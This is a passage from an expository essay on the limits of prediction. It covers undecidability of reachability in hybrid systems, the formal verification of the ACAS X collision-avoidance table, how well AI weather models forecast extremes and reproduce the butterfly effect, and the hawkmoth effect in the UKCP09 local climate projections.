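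A map of this kind can simulate a Turing machine. The symbols to the left of the machine's head become the digits of one coordinate, and those to the right become the digits of another. When the head moves one place, the digits of both coordinates shift one place, which takes only multiplication, division and addition. The path reaches the origin exactly when the machine accepts its input.

The starting point and every constant in the rules are exact fractions, so measurement error plays no part here, unlike in sensitive dependence. A computer can calculate the point's position after a million steps, but no procedure can determine, for every such map and starting point, whether the path will ever reach the origin. The limit therefore applies to forecasts over unlimited time, not to forecasts for a fixed date.

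### Does undecidability depend on perfect precision?

Both constructions fail if a small disturbance alters the stored numbers. Asarin and Bouajjani describe a "folklore conjecture" that undecidability comes from this fragility and never occurs in real systems. To test this, they added noise of up to ε at every step and counted a state as reachable if the system could reach it for every ε above zero. They called a system robust if it had the same reachable states under this definition as it had without noise.

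For robust systems the reachability question is decidable. One can run two searches side by side:

- The first follows the exact system and stops if it reaches the hazard.
- The second divides the space into small cubes and records which cubes can lead to which, with some allowance for error. It stops if no chain of cubes leads to the hazard, and otherwise tries again with smaller cubes.

If a robust system can't reach the hazard, some grid is fine enough to prove it, so one of the two searches always stops for a robust system. An engineer can start both without knowing whether the system is robust, but if it isn't, both searches may run forever.

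Noise alone does not make the problem decidable, however. Asarin and Bouajjani took a map that imitates a Turing machine, added a height coordinate that stays constant without noise, and put the hazard at a lower height. If the machine runs forever, even the slightest noise can eventually move the point down to the hazard. If the machine halts and the noise is small enough, the path ends before the point gets there. Deciding whether the noisy system can reach the hazard would therefore solve the halting problem. Noise also changes what a search can confirm. In the exact system, a search will eventually confirm danger if the hazard is reachable, but with vanishingly small noise, it is safety that a search is sure to confirm eventually if the system is safe.

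A more practical approach is to choose the size of the disturbance in advance. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, proved that a procedure can always return one of two correct answers:

- "Safe" means that the system does not reach the hazard within a given time and a given number of mode changes.
- "δ-unsafe" means that it would reach the hazard if the numbers in the model changed by some amount up to δ.

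Both answers can be true at once, and then the procedure may return either. Suppose the chemical tank becomes hazardous at 23.75 degrees. The tank can reach only about 23.71, so "safe" is correct. With δ = 0.1, "δ-unsafe" is also correct, because the tank would reach a threshold of 23.65. With a small enough δ, only "safe" is correct. The problem is decidable because the procedure never has to settle an exact tie. Gao and colleagues built a tool, dReach, that applies the method to models from biomedicine and robotics.

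Other definitions of imprecision give a less encouraging result. Henzinger and Raskin, in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* (2000), considered automata that cannot distinguish between runs whose events occur at nearly the same times. A hazard counts as reachable only if a bundle of neighbouring runs leads to it. They proved that reachability is still undecidable for rectangular automata under this definition. Their construction stores a counter value in the timing of a pair of events, and the next pair may fall anywhere inside a window set by the previous one. The windows can become extremely narrow but always have some width, so the construction never requires two times to be equal.

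| | Disturbance | When a hazard counts as reachable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asarin and Bouajjani | Noise up to ε at every step | The system can reach it for every ε above zero | Decidable for robust systems, undecidable in general |
| Henzinger and Raskin | Small shifts in the timing of events | A bundle of neighbouring runs reaches it, however narrow the bundle | Undecidable |
| Gao and colleagues | Changes up to a fixed δ in the model's numbers | Some change up to δ lets the system reach it | A correct answer every time, for limited time and mode changes |

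Asarin and Bouajjani's definition adds hazards that the ideal system narrowly avoids, while Henzinger and Raskin's removes hazards that only a perfectly timed run can reach. Neither definition sets a smallest disturbance that matters. Henzinger and Raskin note that rounding time to a fixed precision does make many of these problems decidable.

A fixed δ seems the best choice for engineering. Sensors and motors have known tolerances, and Gao and colleagues argue that a machine that becomes dangerous within those tolerances should count as unsafe. The main drawback is the time limit. A limit of a few minutes may suffice for two aircraft passing each other, but not for a tank that runs for years.

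### What analysts proved about ACAS X

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to succeed TCAS, which dates from the 1970s. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to change or hold the aircraft's vertical speed, for example "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

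The system chooses its advice from a large table of scores that its designers computed in advance by weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The table divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, too many for a direct proof with the usual methods. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, which the FAA helped fund, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) instead first proved, without using the table, the conditions under which each piece of advice is safe. They then checked whether the table's advice met those conditions.

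The proof models the encounter as a hybrid automaton in which the advice changes in discrete steps and the aircraft move continuously. If the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the slowest response the model allows is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches that speed, then hold it. Every other permitted path lies above this one. So if the other aircraft always stays to the side of the danger zone around the slowest path, or below it, no permitted response leads to a near collision. Jeannin and colleagues turned this reasoning into computer-checked proofs with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. The proofs cover unlimited time, changes of advice and delays in the pilot's response.

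They then checked the table at 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advice, which took a cluster of 480 processor cores about eight days. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advice broke the proven conditions but some other advice would have met them. In one counterexample, the other aircraft is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, and the two are closing at 200 feet per second. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second, the other is descending at 25, and the table's advice is "do not climb". The aircraft meet 20 seconds later. If the other aircraft keeps descending at the same rate, a pilot who levels off immediately will be 100 feet below it, while one who keeps climbing at 33 feet per second will be 560 feet above it.

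| | Pilot keeps climbing | Pilot follows "do not climb" |
|---|---|---|
| Height gained by the pilot's aircraft | 660 feet | about 68 feet |
| Other aircraft's height above the pilot's starting altitude | 100 feet | 100 feet |
| Vertical separation | 560 feet | about 32 feet |

In this case, the advice itself causes a near collision unless the system corrects the advice in time. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and was addressing it in a later version.

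Most counterexamples were less serious. The analysts first required every piece of advice to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. About 15 billion of the roughly 196 billion states in which the system had given no previous advice failed this test. The designers considered many of these false alarms, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. The analysts therefore proved a second set of conditions, which accept advice that a later instruction can still correct. That left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, or at most about 0.14% of the states, depending on assumptions about the pilot's delay and acceleration.

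In one of the remaining cases, both aircraft are descending, 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet vertically, and the table's advice to the pilot is to maintain the descent. Even the strongest later instruction to descend could not prevent a near collision, but an early instruction to climb would have. In a further 11 to 14 billion states, no available advice met the proven conditions. Not all of these states are dangerous, because the conditions are over-approximations, so some safe advice does not meet them. Jeannin and colleagues gave the ACAS X team test encounters based on the counterexamples.

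The proofs establish the safety conditions but do not prove that ACAS X is safe. Jeannin and colleagues call their check of the table a test, because the real system also interpolates between the points they checked. They also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, a pilot who follows the advice within a set delay, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. Real encounters can violate these assumptions, as in 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions.

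*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) later relaxed the assumption about the other aircraft by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. The paper proved conditions under which the pilot receiving the advice can always avoid a near collision, whatever the other pilot does within set limits. Some limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft.

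### Neural networks and newer proof tools

Researchers have also tried replacing the table with a neural network. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports that a network can cut storage by a factor of 1,000 with similar performance in simulation. Much of this research uses simplified public imitations of ACAS X because some versions of the real system were not public. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) introduced two such imitations and proved that networks for both were safe, provided the aircraft accelerate and turn within set limits.

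Many tools that analyse a neural network together with the physics cover only a limited time, often seconds. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) objects that a car's cruise control has to be safe however long the trip lasts. Its method starts from a proof that any controller that follows certain rules is safe for unlimited time. A second tool then checks that the network follows those rules for every relevant input, without further analysis of the physics. On a collision-avoidance benchmark, the method proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time and mapped every region of counterexamples in others.

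Work on these methods continued in 2026. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) returns to procedures for robust systems, and *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) applies language models to proofs that have needed much expert labour. Tool developers also compared their programs again that year, and *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) cites the comparison for nonlinear systems.

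The ACAS X proofs have become easier to adapt. Jeannin and colleagues needed two versions of each safety condition, one convenient for proofs and one that a computer could check quickly against the table. Proving safety directly from the second version had been much harder. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses a method for changing a model and carrying its proof over. When the method is applied to Jeannin and colleagues' first model, safety with the second version follows easily from the original theorem.

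## Storm and extreme weather forecasts

Weather forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere, whereas the proofs about the collision-avoidance system ACAS X assumed perfect knowledge of where both aircraft were. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, small errors in the starting state eventually ruin a forecast. Most estimates put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

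In practice, forecasts lose much of their value after about a week, mainly because of errors in the starting data that better methods could still reduce. Forecasters express the remaining uncertainty as probabilities, which are often enough to decide whether to close a port or evacuate a town. AI weather models have renewed debate about the two-week limit. They also raise a more urgent question for hazard forecasts, which is whether a model trained on past weather can warn of unprecedented weather.

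### Lorenz's arguments of 1963 and 1969

Edward Lorenz's 1963 model describes a layer of fluid heated from below, with three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x is the speed at which the fluid overturns, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. Small errors grow on average as e^(0.9t), so by the formula for the prediction horizon, each tenfold improvement in the initial measurement adds about 2.5 units of model time. This small gain is the same for every tenfold improvement, so in principle enough of them would allow a forecast of any length.

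In 1969 Lorenz argued that each improvement in measuring the atmosphere extends forecasts by less time than the one before. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to weather systems as wide as a continent. Better instruments confine the initial error to smaller scales, where it grows faster.

A simplified calculation shows how this produces a fixed limit. Suppose an error takes 5 days to spread from the second-largest scale of motion to the largest, which is twice as big. In the kind of turbulence Lorenz considered, this time shrinks by a factor of 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, each time the scale halves. An error that starts at an extremely small scale then reaches the largest after

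5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

| Number of scales the error must climb | Forecast length if errors spread equally fast at all scales | Forecast length if errors spread faster at small scales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 days | 5.0 days |
| 2 | 10 days | 8.1 days |
| 3 | 15 days | 10.1 days |
| 6 | 30 days | 12.7 days |
| 10 | 50 days | 13.4 days |

The 5 days are only illustrative, and the sum is finite only if the spreading time shrinks fast enough. Observed winds follow this kind of turbulence only below about 400 km. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, add that Lorenz's 1969 model omits important atmospheric processes, a criticism Lorenz later accepted. The 1969 argument therefore does not prove that the atmosphere has such a limit, and most of the evidence for one comes from detailed simulations.

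Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe what happens in such simulations when two runs start almost identically:

1. Tiny differences grow extremely fast in thunderstorms and heavy rain. Within 6 to 12 hours the two runs have entirely different clouds.
2. The differences spread outwards through waves and through air flowing away from the storm tops.
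3. They then grow more slowly, doubling about once a day, until even the largest weather patterns differ.

Selz and Craig use "butterfly effect" for this whole sequence. People often use the phrase for any sensitive dependence on initial conditions, including that of the 1963 model, and this difference in meaning causes some of the confusion in the dispute over AI models.

### Where the two-week figure came from

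The two-week limit is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper. Vonich and Hakim trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. Extrapolating from that rate suggested a limit of about two weeks, by which time an error has grown roughly sevenfold.

Much better models have produced similar estimates. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that starting errors ten times smaller than today's would extend useful forecasts for the mid-latitudes to about 15 days. In other simulations, the differences between near-identical runs levelled off after 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics. Selz and Craig obtained 12 to 13 days, measured to the point when the differences in wind energy reached a quarter of their eventual maximum. A looser criterion would give a longer time, so the estimate depends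 partly on how much error the user will tolerate.

Today's forecasts fail well before any of these limits. In *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, Craig and Selz compare three cases, this time stopping the clock at half the maximum:

| Forecast | Useful length |
|---|---|
| Current system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) | 7 days |
| Perfect model, current starting errors | 8.5 days |
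| Perfect model, starting errors cut to about a tenth | 13 days |

Most of the possible improvement therefore lies in a better estimate of the starting state, which may not require more instruments. The useful length of ECMWF's forecasts grew by 1.1 days between 2002 and 2018, and Craig and Selz attribute only about a quarter of that gain to new observations. They expect most future improvement to come from better ways of combining observations with the model.

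### How forecasters make and test an ensemble

An ensemble forecast consists of many runs of a model from slightly different starting states. ECMWF's has 50 members, which it produces roughly as follows:

1. It estimates the current state of the atmosphere by correcting a recent short forecast with new observations.
2. It repeats this estimate with small changes to the observations and the model. The differences between the results indicate how uncertain the starting state is.
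3. It adds disturbances with the patterns that grow fastest.
4. It runs the model from each starting state, with variations in the approximate rules for clouds and other processes too small to simulate.

If 15 of the ensemble's 50 members show a storm passing over a port, the forecast probability is 30%. This number is trustworthy only if the ensemble is calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time.

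One way forecasters test an ensemble's calibration is to compare the spread of its members with the typical error of their average, since the two should be about equal. Another is to count how often the outcome lies above every member, which for 50 members should happen about once in 51 forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) applied such tests to forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022. The spread of ECMWF's ensemble was only 65–70% of its error at short range and about 88% at five days. The ensemble was overconfident, and the temperatures that fell outside its range were mostly warmer than every member had forecast.

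The problem was worse for extremes. For every 100 heat records implied by the ensemble's probabilities, 148 occurred, and between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member. In London on 19 July 2022, for example, the noon temperature was higher than all the forecasts made three and a half days earlier. Weather services usually correct such errors statistically. A standard correction reduced the share of records hotter than every member to 9–16%, but the corrected forecast predicted too many records, with only 72 occurring for every 100 implied.

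Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated but cannot tell a wet day from a dry one. Forecasters therefore also use scores that reward both calibration and information. The Brier score of a single forecast is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose the true probability is 30%. A forecaster who reports 30% scores 0.49 when the event happens and 0.09 when it does not, for an average of 0.21. One who exaggerates and reports 60% averages 0.30. The best strategy is to report the true probability.

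### From probabilities to a warning for a typhoon

Typhoon Bualoi in 2025 shows why a warning service needs more than a single best guess. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) plots the storm's positions in ECMWF's ensemble at several lead times. At intermediate lead times, the ensemble members split into distinct clusters, which correspond to different possible paths. The average position can fall between clusters, where few or no members place the storm, so a service that relied on it could warn the wrong stretch of coast.

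A simple rule turns the ensemble into a decision. Let C be the cost of protective action and L the loss that the action would prevent if the storm came. Acting costs C whatever happens, while doing nothing costs pL on average, where p is the probability of the storm. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

p > C/L.

Suppose a storm like Bualoi hits a port in 15 of 50 ensemble members, so p is 30%. If closing the port costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million in damage, the authority should close it at any probability above 10%, so it should act now. If evacuating a nearby district costs $4 million and would prevent $10 million in losses, the threshold is 40%, and the service should wait for the next forecast. A service that puts a higher value on the lives at risk would evacuate at a lower probability. It must also consider how long an evacuation takes, because a later forecast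 will be more certain but may come too late.

The rule works only with calibrated probabilities. If an ensemble underestimated the probability of storms as much as ECMWF's ensemble underestimated that of heat records, storms given a 20% chance would occur about 30% of the time, and a service that acts at 25% would wrongly do nothing. Because this kind of decision needs only reliable odds, chaos is a smaller obstacle to it than poor calibration.

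### Starting states fitted to the weather of 2020

Most AI weather models are trained on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Given the current state of the atmosphere, they predict the state 6 to 24 hours later, and repeat the step to forecast further ahead. They run thousands of times faster than models that solve the equations of motion. Researchers can also easily calculate how a change in the input would alter the output, which Vonich and Hakim did to look for better starting states.

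They worked with a small version of GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, and with ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. For 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, they did the following:

1. Run GraphCast from the ERA5 starting state for two days.
2. Compare the result with what ERA5 shows for those two days.
3. Calculate which small changes to the starting state would reduce the error, and make them.
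4. Repeat many times, then extend the run by three days and start again, until it covers 14 days.

At ten days, the adjusted starting states reduced squared error by 86% on average, which means the typical error shrank by about 63%. The reduction in squared error was at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the fitting to 32 days with more precise arithmetic. By a common standard, these runs remained useful for 27.5 days, and were statistically better than the ordinary forecasts until day 33.

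These runs are hindcasts, meaning forecasts of past dates. Adjusting the starting state for 1 March requires data on the weather from 1 March onwards, which no forecaster has on that day. The 33-day figure is only one day longer than the period used for fitting. Vonich and Hakim say they have no method for finding such starting states in real time.

The results suggest that little of the benefit would be available in advance. A forecaster could apply the average adjustment, a slightly stronger circulation in the tropics, every day, but by itself it reduced errors by only 1–2%. Most of the rest was specific to the day, and for temperature and wind the similarity between one day's adjustments and later ones faded within about a day and a half.

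A fitted starting state can also improve a forecast for the wrong reasons. It may contain a slightly wrong large-scale pattern that later happens to offset errors in GraphCast itself, or the effects of small-scale disturbances that GraphCast cannot represent. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. The adjusted states reduced Pangu-Weather's error most at four days, by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same range. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, so the test was somewhat unfair to the method, but the difference still suggests that much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

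Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a similar technique in *Gray Swan Factory* to produce weather that never happened. They made small changes to the starting state for Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered run, Fiona turned west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure fell lower than Sandy's. If small changes can make a model produce a storm that did not occur, then finding a starting state that leads to the observed weather is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted that weather.

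Vonich and Hakim have two good replies. The 14-day runs had to match the whole globe at 56 successive times, which is much harder than steering one storm, and they matched the real atmosphere, as recorded in ERA5, rather than another run of the same model. They think the simplest explanation is that the large-scale atmosphere is predictable for at least 30 days and that fast-growing small errors affect it only weakly. Their results show that GraphCast can follow the actual weather for a month from suitable initial conditions, but not that a forecaster whose initial conditions contain small, unknown errors could do the same, which is the case Lorenz's limit concerns.

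### Whether AI models reproduce the butterfly effect

Selz and Craig tested whether AI models contain the mechanism behind the limit. They ran six, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, from five starting states whose differences were a thousandth the size of normal starting errors. For comparison, they also ran ICON, a physics-based German model. In ICON, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold within 12 hours.

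None of the AI models reproduced this behaviour in a physically consistent way. In Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, tiny differences grew no faster than large ones. These models behaved like Lorenz's 1963 system, in which better measurements extend the forecast indefinitely. Four others, including GraphCast, showed some faster early growth and signs of a limit. But this growth was not concentrated in areas of rain, and Selz and Craig traced it to numerical noise. In two of these four models, it disappeared when the same program ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

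This weakens the case for 30-day predictability, because a model without the mechanism cannot be used to test whether the mechanism limits the real atmosphere. However, the main comparisons used a single starting date and treated a physics-based simulation as the best available stand-in for reality.

In August 2026, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues proposed in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the models both forecast well and lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast motions. The models learn the average influence of those motions on large weather systems, but not how quickly the motions amplify errors.

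Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this idea on a simple system, also devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design on data with different amounts of detail. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data developed rapid error growth like that of the true system, and their forecasts were about seven times worse.

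The published versions of Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. The version with one-hour steps had rapid, butterfly-like error growth and gave useful forecasts for only 2 days. This comparison is less clear than the one with the simple system, because a model that takes 24 times as many steps also has more chances to add its own errors.

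The same researchers trained networks to run the weather backwards, which should be practically impossible because errors grow rapidly when a computer solves the physical equations in reverse. Their network was useful for 6.5 days into the past. AI models seem to have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues consider this smoothness an advantage for forecasting large weather systems but a defect for studying the limits of predictability. They also warn against assuming that an AI model is wrong whenever it disagrees with a physics-based one, since physics-based models have known faults too.

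*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, September 2026) examined four newer AI models that produce ensembles. In all four, errors moved from smaller to larger scales over time, as they should. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to reproduce the fast initial growth of errors at small scales. At a scale of about 400 km, though, three of the four models began with differences already near their maximum. Only the fourth could have shown such growth at that scale, and it did not.

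Other researchers report that AI models are sensitive to small changes. In *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models in Unusual Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast*, Leung (2026) found that under some conditions, small changes to the starting state altered Pangu-Weather's forecasts for Typhoon Khanun, which followed a zigzag path in 2023. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2026) reports that disturbances designed to grow as fast as possible strongly affected cyclone tracks in another AI model. These findings are compatible with those of Selz and Craig. They show the ordinary sensitive dependence of Lorenz's 1963 model, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues also find in AI models, but do not establish the accelerating error growth Lorenz described in 1969.

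The missing mechanism probably makes little difference to storm warnings at present. Selz and Craig estimate that it becomes dominant only when starting errors fall to about a tenth of their current size, and they see no sign that its absence harms everyday forecasts. They mention possible exceptions, such as large thunderstorm outbreaks over North America and tropical cyclones that move into the mid-latitudes.

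### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

A physics-based model solves the same equations whether or not the weather is unprecedented, but an AI model learns from past examples and might fail when conditions go beyond them. In early 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model underestimated how often temperatures and winds would break records and by how much. All three did worse than ECMWF's physics-based model, and their errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins.

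Later studies have attributed much of this result to the type of forecast. These AI models are trained to give a single value with a small average error, which favours the middle of the possible outcomes. If the record is 40 °C and the temperature is equally likely to reach 36 °C or 42 °C, the best single value by squared error is 39 °C, which predicts no record even though the chance of one is 50%. A physics-based run instead simulates one possible outcome, which may be 42 °C.

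In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the resulting mistakes, using forecasts for 2022 made one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Heat records missed | Heat-record forecasts that were false alarms | Wind records missed | Wind-record forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based model | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
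| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

When Biegert and colleagues measured errors only on days when a record occurred, the physics-based model generally performed best, as in the earlier study. But this test ignores false alarms, so a forecaster could do well on it by predicting records all the time. On a score that also counts false alarms, the AI models did better at longer ranges. However, this score penalises a false alarm about three times as heavily as a comparable miss, while most warning services would consider a miss worse. The models contained similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mainly in how often they predicted them.

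A probability avoids this problem, since users can choose a threshold based on how harmful a miss or a false alarm would be to them. Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which can provide probabilities. For heat records three days ahead, Google DeepMind's GenCast and WeatherNext 2 improved on the Brier score of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by 21% and 24%, respectively. Both were well calibrated even for records. Between 9% and 21% of records exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 39–45% for the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble. Checks against weather stations confirmed the ranking.

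*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's, also for 2022, and included cold and wind. Its main score covers only the part of a forecast beyond the old record.

| Type of record | AI improvement at 2 days | AI improvement at 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18–34% | 2–10% |
| Cold | 34–41% | 9–17% |

Three of the four AI ensembles forecast wind better at the level of the old record. In ten-day forecasts, two of those three lost their advantage when the old record was broken by a wide margin. The fourth ensemble, a reduced version of GenCast, was worse throughout.

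A better average score does not always mean better warnings of the records that occur. In two-day heat forecasts, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases where no record was set and the model had correctly given one a lower probability. When records were set, it did no better than ECMWF's ensemble. The ranking also depended on the reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues replaced ERA5 with ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather, the other three AI models generally fell behind on heat records close to the previous record, though most regained the lead on more extreme ones.

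On balance, the evidence indicates that AI models can forecast temperatures beyond a local record. The evidence is weaker for the most extreme cases, because only 28 observations in Van Velthoven and colleagues' data broke a heat record by the widest margin they tested. Local records are also a mild test of how models handle unfamiliar conditions, because global training data may include similar weather from elsewhere.

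### Cyclones stronger than those in the training data

AI models are better at predicting where a tropical cyclone will go than how strong it will be. Chalumeau and colleagues compared ensembles on 41 storms from 2025. The model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the storms, and GenCast did for 78%. But both AI models tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference value on average.

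The training data are a likely cause of the bias, because ERA5 itself underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Additional training on ECMWF's operational data did not remove it. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) shows a partial remedy in the case of Typhoon Saola in 2023. A small statistical model estimated the storm's strength from the surrounding conditions in the AI forecast and recovered much of the missing accuracy. A warning service could use AI ensembles to forecast a storm's path, but it should not rely on their peak winds without correction.

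*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI model trained without the strongest tropical cyclones could not forecast storms of Category 5, the highest class. The experimenters concluded that the model could not extrapolate from weaker storms. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note, however, that AI models can learn from similar events in other regions. A storm without precedent in one ocean may therefore be predictable if comparable storms have occurred in another, but this does not help with forecasting a storm stronger than any on record anywhere.

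None of these comparisons has yet repeated the withholding experiment on the newest ensembles, so the ensembles' success with heat records does not settle the question for cyclones. Until someone repeats it, physics-based models remain an important check on AI forecasts of exceptional storms. Hakim and Agrawal also produced unprecedented storms like the altered Fiona from four other Atlantic hurricanes, and suggest using such storms for emergency planning and infrastructure design. The storms come without probability estimates, but they add to the list of things that can go wrong.

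## Local climate projections used to plan infrastructure

Weather services can check a storm forecast within days, and they discover from such checks that their ensembles are overconfident. An engineer designing a drain or a sea wall for the 2080s cannot check a climate projection this way. The UK government nonetheless published projections in 2009, known as UKCP09, that gave planners detailed local probabilities for the rest of the century.

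Critics of UKCP09, the UK's 2009 climate projections, objected that even a tiny error in a model's equations can make its probabilities misleading, however well the starting state is known. They call this the hawkmoth effect. Their main example is sound, but nobody has proved that it carries over to climate statistics. A more ordinary weakness of UKCP09 is that climate models have substantial errors and share many of them. Planners can avoid relying on exact probabilities by choosing measures that work across many projections and can be changed later.

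### What UKCP09 offered

The Met Office, the UK's weather service, ran many versions of one climate model with different values for uncertain quantities, such as how fast ice falls out of clouds. It gave more weight to versions that matched past observations, and used other centres' models to estimate how wrong its own might be. This produced a set of probabilities for each 25 km square of the country. Under medium emissions, for example, the central estimate was that summers in parts of southern England would be 4.2 °C warmer by the 2080s than in 1961–1990, with a 10% chance of less than 2.2 °C of warming and a 10% chance of more than 6.8 °C. Another tool generated artificial daily weather for 5 km squares.

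An engineer could take the 90% value for the hottest day in London and size a cooling system to match. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2013) argued in *The myopia of imperfect climate models* that treating such model outputs as probabilities fit for decisions can be seriously misleading, because all current climate models have acknowledged systematic errors. Their objection concerns the local detail and does not cast doubt on climate change itself.

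### A fish pond with a slightly wrong equation

The general argument comes from Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*. They imagine a forecaster who predicts the number of fish in a pond. Let r be the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The forecaster's model is the logistic map, in which next week's density is

L = 4r(1 − r).

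The true rule is slightly different. Written in terms of L, next week's density is really

L − 0.02L(1 − L).

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005, or half a percent of the pond's capacity, and their graphs are hard to tell apart. Suppose a count puts the density between 0.1999 and 0.2001. Applying each rule repeatedly to that range gives the following results.

| Week | Range forecast by the model | Range under the true rule |
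|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1999–0.2001 | 0.1999–0.2001 |
| 2 | 0.921–0.922 | 0.925–0.926 |
| 4 | 0.820–0.823 | 0.788–0.791 |
| 6 | 0.968–0.973 | 0.890–0.900 |
| 8 | 0.371–0.434 | 0.913–0.947 |

By week 8, the model assigns zero probability to every density the pond could actually have. Even a perfect count would not help, because from a density of exactly 0.2, the model forecasts 0.402 and the pond reaches 0.931.

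The cause is the same amplification that makes the pond chaotic. The logistic map doubles small errors each week on average, so an error of 0.005 in the first week can grow to about 0.6 by the eighth. An ensemble of starting states spreads out as the measurement error grows, so its probabilities are still reliable if the equations are right. But a wrong equation adds a new error every week, which the ensemble does not represent.

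Frigg and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2,048 starting distributions, each made up of 1,024 points, to check that they had not picked an unlucky start. They divided the possible densities into 32 equal intervals and compared the model's probabilities with the true ones. At week 8 the two agreed in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, they were about as far apart as in the main example, where they did not overlap at all. A real forecaster cannot tell which forecasts are good this way, because they have no true rule to compare the model with.

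### The betting test

At four weeks the model's probabilities still looked close to the true ones. To test whether they were close enough, Frigg and colleagues had the forecaster open a casino that takes bets on the density four weeks ahead. For each pound staked on an interval, the casino pays 1/p pounds, where p is the model's probability for that interval. Nine gamblers, who have no information that the casino lacks, each bet a tenth of their money every round. Each gambler always bets on intervals in one band of probability, such as between 1/16 and 1/8.

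After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine bettors had at least ten times their original money, and the other two had gone broke. When Frigg and colleagues gave the casino £1 million and repeated the game from each of the 2,048 starting points, most casinos failed within a few rounds and the last one failed after 40.

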